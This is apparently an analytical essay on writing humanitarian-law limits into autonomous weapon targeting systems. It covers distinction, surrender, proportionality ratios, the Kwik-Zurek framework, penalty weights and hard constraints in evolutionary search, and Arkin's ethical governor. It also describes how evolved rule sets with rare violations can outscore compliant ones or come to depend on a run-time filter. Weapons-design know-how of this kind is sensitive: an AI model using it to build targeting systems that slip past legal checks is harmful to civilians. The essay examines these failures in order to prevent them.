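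A program can check authorisation by searching the log for an approval that came from someone entitled to give it, covers this target and has not expired. The expiry time matters because a target's status can change. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A program can't tell from the log whether the person who approved the attack gave it any thought.

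A list of protected objects covers only what someone has put on it. A weapon could follow a rule set with a violation rate of zero and still destroy a clinic that opened last week and is not yet listed. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a talk on improving compliance, recommends investing in digital records of the civilian environment and in secure communication with civilians and aid organisations. Under these recommendations, much of the work takes place outside the weapon, and an auditor should ask who updates the list and how often.

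The ICRC wants a new treaty to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many strikes it makes, all of which can also be measured. These limits reduce the number of situations a commander has to foresee when activating the weapon, but they can't replace legal judgement. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which resembles an area limit except that somebody has to establish that no civilians are present.

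### Distinction and surrender

A specification for distinction can refer to what an object really is or, like the hold-fire rule, to how the system has classified it. A program can check both versions in a simulator, which stores what each object really is, but only the second in the field, where the system has only its own classification.

How well a classifier can identify military objectives depends on the type of target. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify by their nature. Other objects, such as a hotel that houses troops, qualify only through their location, use or intended purpose. The ICRC points out that an enemy submarine's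 sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. Intended purpose is even harder to classify because it depends on the enemy's plans.

Even a good classifier can fail where civilians are numerous. Suppose one recognises 99 per cent of military trucks and mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 10 military and 990 civilian trucks, it will label about 10 of each as military, so half of the trucks it labels military will be civilian. Where there are no civilian trucks, it cannot make this mistake. A violation rate therefore means little without a description of the surroundings. The surroundings also matter in law. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, notes that a weapon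 that is poor at telling military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if its designers intend it to operate only underwater.

The specification also needs a rule for doubt. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and a similar presumption covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. A program can apply this by treating "unknown" as "civilian". But the Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends. If engineers require 95 per cent confidence before the system may fire, that figure is their own choice, and a lawyer can't confirm it by looking it up.

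Better sensors may not help a program tell whether a person is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain, but may be a lawful target until the theft is over if the aim is to help the enemy. A camera could record the same movements in both cases.

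Surrender has no single agreed sign. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of a wish to surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a sign of a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may be unconscious or gesture incoherently from pain.

Engineers can still write a partial specification, such as never firing at anyone with raised hands. A program could test this rule, and it would prevent some unlawful attacks, but a weapon that passed the test might still attack people who surrendered in other ways. The ICRC warns that using weapons that can't recognise surrender or helplessness may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, especially when many such weapons are used.

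### Why "excessive" has no exchange rate

To check proportionality, a program needs an estimate of civilian harm, H, an estimate of military advantage, A, and a limit on how much harm is acceptable for each unit of advantage. With p as the limit, the specification becomes:

H / A ≤ p

Civilian deaths can be counted, but military advantage has no natural unit. Suppose the designers give each expected death 1 point, give the destruction of a radar 10 points and set p at 0.2. The program will allow up to two expected deaths. If someone later raises the radar's value to 20 points, the program will allow four, although p is the same. The permitted harm depends on the scale as well as on p, so a reviewer who examines only p could miss this doubling.

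The law does not set a rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It wrote that proportionality often compares "unlike quantities and values". The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently, and it expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

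Some cases are clear. In the committee's examples, bombing a refugee camp because its residents knit socks for soldiers is plainly unlawful, but attacking an ammunition dump should not be forbidden merely because a farmer is ploughing a nearby field. Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, similarly calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard". A designer could set two thresholds, so that the program accepts harm below the lower one, always refuses above the higher one, and sends everything in between to a person. Someone would still have to choose both thresholds, but fewer of the close cases would depend on them.

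An experiment suggests that experts can't settle the close cases by agreement. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople to make proportionality decisions. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts better than the laypeople did, but neither professional group reached reasonable agreement on the decisions. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and each considered two wartime scenarios. The Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped the experts would reveal the coefficient linking military value to permitted casualties, but concluded that "nobody can actually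 say what this number should be".

Two scenarios cover little of what happens in war, and officers may decide differently in a command post than they do on a questionnaire. Even so, if an engineer took p from officers' answers, its value would depend on which officers took part.

Besides the exchange rate, a program would have to assume answers to several questions that the law leaves partly or wholly open:

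- How do different harms compare? Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, ask whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Chatham House sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to quantify.
- How far do the effects extend? The ICRC would count indirect harm, such as the results of damaging a city's infrastructure, at any distance in time or space if it was reasonably foreseeable.
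- How should the program treat small chances of great harm? An average treats a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths as equal to one certain death.
- How much extra danger should soldiers accept to spare civilians? The ICTY committee listed this among the unresolved questions.
- Which strikes belong together?

The answer to the last question can reverse the result. Suppose three strikes on radars each have an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 4. Each has a ratio of 0.25 and fails if p is 0.2. If together they disable an air defence system worth 30 points, the combined ratio is 3/30, or 0.1, and they pass. The ICRC accepts that the advantage of such strikes may be assessed in light of the whole attack if they are aimed at a single composite objective, but not if they are unrelated. A program would need information about whether the strikes share such an objective.

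Armed forces sometimes set numerical limits on civilian casualties, which a program can easily check. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in military decision-making, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from an American military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. But such a limit is a policy choice, and an attack that stays below it may still be disproportionate, since even one death may be excessive if the military gain is trivial.

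Evolution also can't discover how much harm a military advantage justifies. In a 2026 conference paper, *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis evolved rules that label an attack proportional or disproportional. The rules cover 54 situations, which combine levels of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage. Each candidate gives one verdict per situation, and its fitness is the number of verdicts that match expert-defined answers. The version that counted only physical harm matched all 54 by generation 120. A version that included psychological harm matched 52 by generation 250.

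The scores show that the algorithm can recover the answers it is scored against, but the programmer could have copied those answers directly. If the answers were legally wrong, an output with a perfect score would contain the same errors. Maathuis attributes the second version's weaker result to its more complex rules. That seems unlikely, because the fitness function only counts matches in a string of 54 positions, whatever the positions represent. Chance differences between runs are a more plausible explanation.

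### Precautions

A program can check some precautions, such as whether the system stopped an attack after its classification of the target changed, or whether someone sent a warning before the attack. But Article 57 mostly requires what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. A specification can't list every measure that might have been possible.

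An auditor who examines only the rule set can't check whether the attacker should have used a different weapon, because the rule set does not control the other weapons or methods that were available. The ICRC argues that the law may require the attacker to use another weapon if it would have allowed a person to step in before the strike, or allowed a warning to civilians. It does not accept an autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping a precaution.

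The duty to cancel an attack also depends on time. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia. According to the ICTY committee's report, the operator noticed a passenger train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. The operator then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward, and this bomb hit parts of it too. At least ten people died. A rule to cancel on seeing a civilian train could not have prevented the first hit. It could have applied to the second, but only if the system had treated launching the second bomb as a new decision and kept track of the train through smoke and cloud. A specification therefore has to state when the system must check again and what it must do if its view is blocked.

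### A framework of linked legal tests

The 2022 framework by Kwik and colleagues combines many of these rules in the design of a hypothetical targeting system. The design is based on the steps that American and NATO commanders follow: analyse the goals, analyse possible targets, analyse the available weapons and methods, match them to targets, carry out the attack, and assess the results. The legal tests are spread across these steps. For example, distinction is tested during the analysis of targets, and proportionality during the analysis of weapons and methods.

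The design has two halves. The "cognitive" half, which can use learned components such as neural networks, generates possible decisions, each a combination of target, weapon and method. It then predicts their results and estimates the harm and advantage each result would bring. The "reasoning" half applies written rules to those estimates. Kwik and colleagues split the design this way because they think a battlefield is too complex for written rules alone, but the legal tests have to be open to inspection.

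For each decision d in situation s, the system calculates an expected value. In the later version by Zurek and colleagues the formula is:

EV(d) = Σ p(r | s, d) · v(r)

The system multiplies the value v of each possible result r by that result's probability and adds up the products, once for military advantage and once for civilians. The function v can be a formula or a model trained on examples that people have scored.

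Three of the written tests compare harm H with advantage A:

1. Article 57(3): between two targets with similar A, choose the one with lower H.
2. Proportionality: a decision is legal only if H/A ≤ p.
3. Minimisation: choose the decision with the lowest H/A.

Other tests remove decisions that a weapons treaty forbids or that do not achieve the commander's goals. The system keeps only the decisions that pass every test and ranks them by military advantage. If none pass, no lawful attack would meet the goals.

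Because the rules are written out, a reader can find problems in them. The 2022 formula for Article 57(3) selects target x if x and y offer similar advantages and x causes less harm. Otherwise, it selects y. Taken literally, it selects y whenever the advantages differ, a case the Article does not cover. The 2023 version corrects this by rejecting a decision only if another offers a comparable advantage with less harm.

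The minimisation test is more debatable. Suppose one option has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 5, and another has a harm of 3 and an advantage of 30. Their ratios of harm to advantage are 0.2 and 0.1, so the test selects the second option, which does three times the harm. Kwik and colleagues point out that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. Their formula goes further, since it can reject the less harmful option even if that option would achieve the mission's goal.

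The tests can also conflict. Suppose option A has the lowest ratio but uses a forbidden munition, while option B uses a permitted munition but has a slightly higher ratio. A fails the treaty test, and B fails the minimisation test because A is still in the comparison. The system then rejects both, although B may be lawful. This error leads to restraint and is easy to fix by removing forbidden options before comparing ratios, but it shows that auditors have to check how the tests work together as well as each test alone.

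Errors in the learned half are harder to find. If p is 0.2, the advantage is 10 and the true expected harm is 4, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.4, which is above p, so the attack should fail. But if the network estimates the harm at 1.5, the ratio is 0.15 and the attack passes, even though the written test worked correctly. Kwik and colleagues therefore propose statistical testing for the learned half and formal and legal checks for the written half.

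The framework leaves several of the hardest tasks to people. Commanders set the goals and decide which tests to delegate, and they remain legally responsible. Somebody has to choose p, and either write the formulas for harm and advantage or score the training examples. The 2023 version adds a module for distinction, but Zurek and colleagues assume that it works. They expect that telling military from civilian aircraft will soon be feasible, but that recognising direct participation in hostilities will be much harder. A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of the formal model, but Zurek and colleagues see the main difficulty as valuing harm and advantage, not the reasoning that follows.

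### Should these judgements be coded at all?

The main argument for coding the limits is consistency. A program with fixed tests gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas the experts and officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment disagreed with one another. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" to restrain armed robots, has long argued that machines could follow the rules better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. The law scholar André Oboler argues in AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* that greater precision may also spare civilians. Explicit tests also leave a record, so investigators can see which tests an attack passed and what figures were used. In 2026 Maathuis described genetic algorithms as a "responsible, transparent, adaptive, and interpretable" way to automate proportionality assessment.

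Consistency is valuable only if the rule and its inputs are sound. A badly chosen p can affect more attacks than one commander's poor judgement, because it affects every system that runs the program. Maathuis did not compare the evolved rules with soldiers' decisions. Such a comparison would be difficult in close cases because there are no agreed correct answers.

Opponents argue that the law requires a person to judge each situation. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack. In its view, signs of a person's status and changes in an object's use vary without limit, so no target profile written in advance can cover them. Human Rights Watch, which AFCEA quotes, adds that machines "don't understand context or consequences" and that moral responsibility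 is lost without such understanding.

Using numbers could also change how people judge. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces quantification in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI, and argues that relying too heavily on computer models could displace qualitative judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. The danger would remain even if a person made the final decision, because they might simply accept the program's ratio.

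*Warfare* (2026) gives another objection, from criminal law, that a machine has no guilty mind, so the threat of punishment can't make it careful. *Warfare* also gives the partial reply that it may make more sense to blame the person who decided to use the weapon than the weapon itself.

In its latest proposals, from August 2026, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. It said it could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. The proposals would also avoid the hardest classifications. A ban on targeting people is easier to specify than the law of distinction, because the system has to recognise people but does not have to decide whether they are fighting, surrendering or stealing weapons for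 money.

Zurek and colleagues and the ICRC are fairly close on objects such as warships in areas without civilians. Zurek and colleagues expect classification to be feasible for some such targets, and the ICRC would allow these attacks under strict limits and human supervision. They disagree mainly about people, objects with both civilian and military uses, and attacks that endanger civilians. Zurek and colleagues suggest that human judgement might enter earlier, through the formulas and the scored examples, but leave open whether this counts as human control. The ICRC's argument implies that this earlier judgement is not enough, because people who score examples in advance can't know the circumstances of a future attack. Experiments show that human judgements of proportionality are unreliable, but this does not favour coding, because a model trained on those judgements would have no better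 source for the right answer.

Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the same experiment that, since experts can't agree on a number, the law should concentrate on what the armed forces do before an attack and how they investigate the harm afterwards. Parts of that process are easy to specify. A program can check whether someone estimated the civilian harm, how old the information was and whether anyone compared the estimate with the outcome, but it can't check whether the harm was excessive.

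## Should a limit be a penalty, a hard constraint or a separate filter?

Engineers can enforce a written specification in three ways. A penalty term lowers the score of any rule set that violates the specification. A hard constraint stops the search from accepting such a rule set. A run-time filter blocks forbidden actions while the system is in use. A project can combine all three, but each lets some violations through.

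### When a violating rule set still wins

With a penalty term, the fitness of a rule set r becomes:

F(r) = P(r) − w·V(r)

P is its performance, V is its number of violations per 100 episodes, and the weight w is the number of points it loses for each violation. A rule set B with more violations than A still beats A if:

P(B) − P(A) > w·[V(B) − V(A)]

B wins when its gain in performance exceeds the weight w times its extra violations. To prevent this, w has to be larger than the gain divided by the extra violations.

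Suppose a search has found three rule sets. Per 100 episodes, A scores 70 with no violations, B scores 85 with 2, and C scores 78 with 0.1, or one in every 1,000 episodes. A beats B only if the penalty weight w exceeds 15/2 = 7.5, and beats C only if w exceeds 8/0.1 = 80.

| Weight | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 83 | 77.9 | B |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 77.5 | C |
| 10 | 70 | 65 | 77 | C |
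| 100 | 70 | −115 | 68 | A |

A designer who had compared only A and B might set the weight at 10 to be safe, and the search would return C. Rarer violations need a larger weight, and no fixed weight is large enough for every rate. Even at a weight of 1,000, a rule set that scores 8 points more than A before the penalty and breaks the limit once in 20,000 episodes would lose only 5 points and still beat A.

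The weight also sets how many wins can offset a violation. If P is the number of episodes won out of 100, a weight of 80 makes one violation equal to 80 lost episodes. This models distinction poorly, because the law does not allow an attack on civilians, however many victories it would bring. A penalty is better suited to comparative duties, such as choosing the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage.

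### Why a huge weight is not a simple fix

A very large penalty weight can keep the search from finding a good design. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, tried different weights on a standard engineering problem, designing a welded beam within five limits. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a design that met all the limits, although each run evaluated about 40,000 designs. With larger weights every run found one, but the best result was in most cases more than 50 per cent worse than the optimum. The first compliant design scored so much better than the others that its copies took over the population before the search could find a better one.

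In a combat simulation, the first compliant rule set the search finds may well be one that never fires, since that satisfies every ban on firing. If a heavy penalty makes the search settle on that rule set, the designers will see a useless controller and may be tempted to lower the penalty's weight.

The usual advice is to keep the penalty just above the level at which violators stop winning. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, calls this the minimum penalty rule and says it is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance where the boundary between compliant and violating candidates lies, particularly when a simulator determines it. In the example, the right weight is a little over 80, but the designers could calculate that only if they already knew about C.

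Some programs therefore start with a small weight and raise it. Coello Coello describes one schedule in which the weight in generation t is (0.5t)^α, with α set to 1 or 2. The weight passes 80 in generation 18 if α is 2, but not until generation 161 if α is 1. With α at 1, a search that stopped after 100 generations would still rank C above A.

Other programs adjust the penalty weight according to how the search is going, and some lower it when the whole population complies. That may be sensible for a beam, where the best design often lies right at a limit. For a ban on attacking civilians, it would mean that a period of full compliance reduces the penalty for the next violation. Coello Coello has proposed evolving the weights in a second population, in which case no person chooses them. An auditor of any such system needs the full history of the weight, because its final value doesn't show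 how lightly violations were penalised earlier.

The designers also have to decide whether to penalize the number of violations or their size. Coello Coello reports that penalties based on a candidate's distance from compliance generally work better than penalties based only on the number of limits it breaks, because they guide the search toward compliance. But many formulas, including the one Deb tested, square the size of the violation, which barely penalizes small violations. Suppose a rule set gains 4 points for each minute it allows firing after an approval expires, and the penalty for x minutes is wx². Its net gain, 4x − wx², is highest at x = 2/w. With w = 10, the best rule set fires up to 12 seconds late, and with w = 100, up to 1.2 seconds late. A penalty of wx, without the square, removes the incentive to fire late once w exceeds 4.

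### Methods that do not need a fixed weight

The simplest alternative to a penalty is to give every violator a score of zero, which researchers call the death penalty. It saves computing time because the program can stop evaluating a candidate at the first violation. Coello Coello warns that the search stagnates if no candidate in the first generation complies, since all the scores are then equal. This could easily happen with random rule sets. If a rule set has 20 entries for unidentified contacts, and each is equally likely to be "fire" or "hold", only about one rule set in a million will hold fire in all 20. The search can't favor a rule set with 19 correct entries over one with none, because both score zero.

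Deb's solution was to compare candidates in pairs under three rules, now known as feasibility rules:

1. A compliant candidate beats a violating one.
2. Between two compliant candidates, the one with better performance wins.
3. Between two violating candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The program never adds performance and violations together, so it needs no weight between them. *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) ranks this method among the most popular and effective, but also reports that it often makes a search settle too early, much as a heavy penalty does. Deb had added measures to keep the population varied.

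If there are several limits, the third rule still implicitly weights them against each other. Suppose rule set X uses an expired approval in four episodes, while Y fires on a civilian object in three. If the program adds up violations, it prefers Y. Until a candidate complies with every limit, such comparisons determine which candidates have offspring. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes adding all violations into one total as normal practice, and contrasts it with newer methods that distinguish the roles of individual constraints.

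Stochastic ranking leaves the choice of criterion partly to chance. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization*, sorted the population by comparing neighbouring candidates. If either candidate violates a limit, the program compares them on performance with a set probability, such as 45 per cent, and otherwise on violations. This lets some promising violators survive, and it improved the search on 13 test problems. But B would outrank A in 45 per cent of direct comparisons, so the top-ranked candidate may be a violator unless the program checks it separately.

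An epsilon-constraint method starts out tolerant and becomes strict. It treats a candidate as compliant as long as its violations do not exceed a threshold ε, which shrinks over time. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, give a common schedule for generation k:

ε(k) = ε(0)·(1 − k/T)^c, and zero after generation T

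If ε starts at 2 violations per 100 episodes, with T = 100 and c = 2, B counts as compliant at the very start and C counts as compliant until generation 77. By then C's rules may have spread through the population, and only the last generations remain to remove those that cause violations. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026), an algorithm of this type, calculates ε from the violations of its current best candidates and keeps it at zero for the last fifth of the computing budget. Rahimi and colleagues note that ε is difficult to control and that the search sometimes settles too early.

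Repair turns a violating candidate into a compliant one, for instance by changing "fire" to "hold" in the rule responsible. As Rahimi and colleagues note, every problem needs its own repair procedure. With a rule set, the difficulty is finding the rule responsible. In a system like SAMUEL, if one rule is changed, another rule whose action is also "fire" may determine the decision instead.

A program can also treat compliance as a second objective alongside performance. One rule set then dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the search would return all three as a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, and a person would choose among them. The front shows the trade-off between performance and compliance. Moving from C to A, for example, lowers performance by 8 points. But the search also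 uses computation to improve B, which nobody could lawfully field. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello say that plain Pareto ranking does too little to steer a search towards compliance. They also describe an algorithm that compared candidates separately on each limit and worked poorly with more than three limits. With that many criteria, few candidates dominate any others, so the ranking provides little guidance.

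Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematical test functions and engineering designs, where the program can calculate exactly how far a candidate exceeds a limit. For a combat rule set, it can only estimate this from a sample of episodes. Good results on a problem such as designing a welded beam are therefore weak evidence that a method would keep rule sets that violate a limit out of a weapon.

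### Leaving the forbidden action out of the rule language

Designers can avoid sampling altogether by making the forbidden rule impossible to write. If the position for "contact unidentified" accepts only "hold", "turn" and "wait", no mutation or recombination can put "fire" there. A decoder can also enforce the limit, by reading each string as instructions for building a rule set and building only compliant ones. Restricting a list of actions is much easier than programming a decoder. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that general-purpose decoders became rare because they are hard to program and need a lot of computing.

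This is the strongest option for limits that refer to the system's own inputs, but it restricts what the rules contain, which may differ from what the system does. With SAMUEL's partial matching, for example, a rule to fire on identified contacts could be triggered by an unidentified one. The designers therefore have to restrict both the rules and the program that interprets them.

The method also doesn't work for limits on outcomes, because whether a shot harms civilians depends on where they are, and a list of permitted actions written in advance can't account for that. The search could also bypass the restriction if it were allowed to lower the identification threshold.

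### How a sampled hard constraint leaks

A program that checks a hard constraint by simulation can reject a candidate only for violations that occur in its sample. With SAMUEL's 20 episodes per candidate, the chance that C commits no violation is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent. For B it is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. A candidate that passes is treated as compliant, and any higher performance then counts in its favour. All the methods described above that measure violations in simulation have this problem, including feasibility rules and an epsilon method in its strict final phase.

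Selection makes the leak worse, because a high-scoring rule set that rarely commits violations can take over the population. Suppose a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, and the constraint rejects every candidate that commits a violation in its 20 episodes. A copy of B that passes has 85/70 = 1.21 times as many offspring as a copy of A, but only 67 per cent of B's copies pass. The combined factor is 0.81, so B becomes rarer relative to A in every generation and is eventually removed. For C the factor is 78/70 × 0.98 = 1.09, so the ratio of C to A grows by about 9 per cent per generation and about eightyfold over 50 generations, ignoring mutation and recombination.

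A larger penalty would not help, because 98 per cent of C's evaluations contain no violation to penalise. Running more episodes per candidate would remove C's advantage once 78/70 × 0.999ⁿ falls below 1, which takes 109 episodes. A rule set with the same score and a tenth of C's violation rate would need about 1,080. The number of episodes needed therefore grows as violations become rarer, just as the required weight does. A search on SAMUEL's scale evaluates 20,000 candidates, so going from 20 episodes per candidate to 1,080 would raise the total from 400,000 episodes to over 21 million.

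Testing only the finalist at length takes less computing, although even 3,000 episodes without a violation would only just rule out a violation rate as high as C's with 95 per cent confidence. If the finalist fails, the designers must not simply test one candidate after another until one passes. A rule set like C has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a violation, so if 20 such rule sets were tested, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent.

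### Arkin's ethical governor

A run-time filter does not depend on what happened in training. The best-known example for weapons is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which sits between a robot's controller and the actuators that carry out its commands. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated unmanned aircraft.

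The governor stores each limit as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description for human readers, a logical condition and a switch that turns it on or off. One record prohibits attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. Limits from the laws of war are in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The current mission's rules of engagement are in short-term memory.

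When the controller outputs a command to attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It converts sensor data, mission data and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "target is identified" or "target is near a medical facility". Identification requires a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
2. It retrieves all the active limits.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the condition of any of them is true, it blocks the attack.
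4. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it blocks the attack.
5. It estimates the harm from each available way of carrying out the attack, discards those that would break a prohibition, and looks for the least harmful one that would still succeed.
6. It compares the remaining harm with a table of what is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. It then either permits the attack in that form or blocks it.

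When the filter blocks an attack, it reports which limit was responsible so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative. It allows an attack only if no limit prohibits it and the mission's rules call for it.

Step 6 is difficult because the law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. The prototype's table allows no civilian harm at the lowest level of necessity and a high level of harm at the highest. Arkin's group described these values as purely hypothetical, and somebody would have to choose real ones.

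The demonstration used two scenarios, with a controller that always tried to attack any identified enemy. In the first, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected every option that would have damaged either building. It then found an option that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and permitted it because the table allowed limited harm. Arkin's group rated the military necessity of the targets as relatively low at one point and as moderate at another, which shows that people may set this number loosely even though lives depend on it.

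These two cases show that the logic runs and that its reasons are easy to trace, but they are not evidence that it would work in the field. The simulation supplied who the soldiers were, what the buildings were and where the civilians were, which are the hardest facts to obtain. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have a similar problem with adaptive controllers, which change their behaviour during flight, for instance after damage. Normal certification requires engineers to specify and verify the software's behaviour in advance, which they can't do for behaviour it learns in flight. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby suggested monitoring the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety argument, and using that monitor to control the switch from the conventional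 controller to the adaptive one.

A learned controller is usually designed to fly by default, with a monitor that hands over to a simpler, trusted backup when a limit is in danger of being broken. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The timing is difficult because the monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limit, so it has to predict as well as measure. Blocking a shot is easier to time, because the system can hold fire at any point up to launch. But holding fire can do harm if the rule set has manoeuvred the system into a position where only firing would save it, or the people it is protecting.

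A monitor can be much simpler than the controller it watches, and engineers may be able to make it free of faults. Rushby calls such a monitor "possibly perfect" and distinguishes its probability of perfection from the controller's reliability. A controller that is 0.999 reliable fails about once in 1,000 uses. Among monitors with a 0.999 probability of perfection, only one design in 1,000 would ever fail. In suitable designs the two risks are independent and can be multiplied, giving 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If this carried over to weapons, adding a filter of that quality would reduce violations by a rule set like C from one in 1,000 episodes to one in a million.

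Rushby adds that where a monitor can trigger different behaviour, its own perfection matters most. A false alarm can create a new danger. In May 1997, while the crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset, a safety mechanism treated the aircraft's true roll rate as implausible and reset part of the electronics. The pilots lost all their instruments. Similarly, a weapon filter that discards surprising data as sensor errors might discard the first sign that a target has become civilian.

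### When the filter uses the same sensors

The risks also can't be multiplied if the controller and the filter rely on the same wrong input. Rushby shows this with two flight computers that perform the same calculation while a checker compares their outputs. An automated analysis found that the checker misses the error when the component that distributes the sensor data gives both computers the same incorrect value, because both then produce the same wrong output. The design is sound only if, whenever both computers receive the same input, that input is correct.

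The weakest point of a separate filter on a weapon is often the assumption that its errors are independent of the rule set's. Suppose a rule set leads to forbidden shots in 2 episodes out of 100, and the filter misses a tenth of forbidden shots. If the errors are independent, an average of 0.2 violations per 100 episodes get through. But if the system attacked in both episodes because its classifier had labelled a civilian truck as military, and the filter uses the same label, both violations get through. A second sensor of a different type would help, as would a check that does not depend on classification, such as the system's position on a map of forbidden areas. Even position can be a shared input if both components use the same satellite signal.

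A filter therefore cannot replace checks during the search, when a penalty or hard constraint can count attacks on actual civilians. Filters are most dependable for limits based on measurements, such as areas, approvals and time, and least dependable for distinction.

### Learning only one part of the controller

Another way to contain a learned component is to give it less to control. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) starts with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of scripted behaviours that a program checks in order of priority. It replaces only the engagement node with a neural network. The nodes for collision avoidance, reaction to threats, return to base, patrol and formation flight are unchanged, and a node with higher priority can take over from the network.

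The network also outputs only a heading and an airspeed, which it holds for about five seconds at a time, and has no output for launching a missile. Dantas and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated fights between two pairs of aircraft. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. Dantas and colleagues say that replacing one node kept the system inspectable. This is true of the tree, where a reviewer can read when the network has control and what can override it, but the network itself is as opaque as any other. An evolved rule set in its place would be easier to read.

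None of the listed nodes enforces a legal limit, but designers could add one that does and place it above the engagement node. It is unknown how well this arrangement would work. The fights were all simulated, at constant altitude, against opponents that did not adapt.

### Training with the filter switched on

Designers have to decide whether the filter should be active while the rules evolve. If it is, and the score counts only what actually happens, rules are not penalized for forbidden shots that the filter blocks. Selection then does not act against the rules that produce such shots, and mutation can add more of them.

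Suppose the filter stops 99 per cent of forbidden shots. A rule set that evolved without it, under a strict penalty, attempts 0.1 forbidden shots per 100 episodes, so 0.001 get through once the filter is added. One that evolved behind the filter attempts 20, so 0.2 get through, 200 times as many. The second rule set would look acceptable in tests with the filter on but would be dangerous if someone switched the filter off. This could happen, because the records in Arkin's governor include a switch that operators can use to override a limit. The shots that get through are also unlikely to be random, since selection favours any forbidden action that raises the score and that the filter misses.

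If the rules evolve without the filter, they may come to depend on actions that it will later block, and their test scores will not measure how the system performs once those actions are blocked. Enforcing a limit afterwards can also make the mission fail, as enforcing a fire-control specification did in one verification study.

It is better to keep the filter on during the search and count every blocked action as a violation in V, so that the search adapts the rules to the filter but still favors rules that trigger it less often. Auditors can then measure the violation rate with and without the filter.

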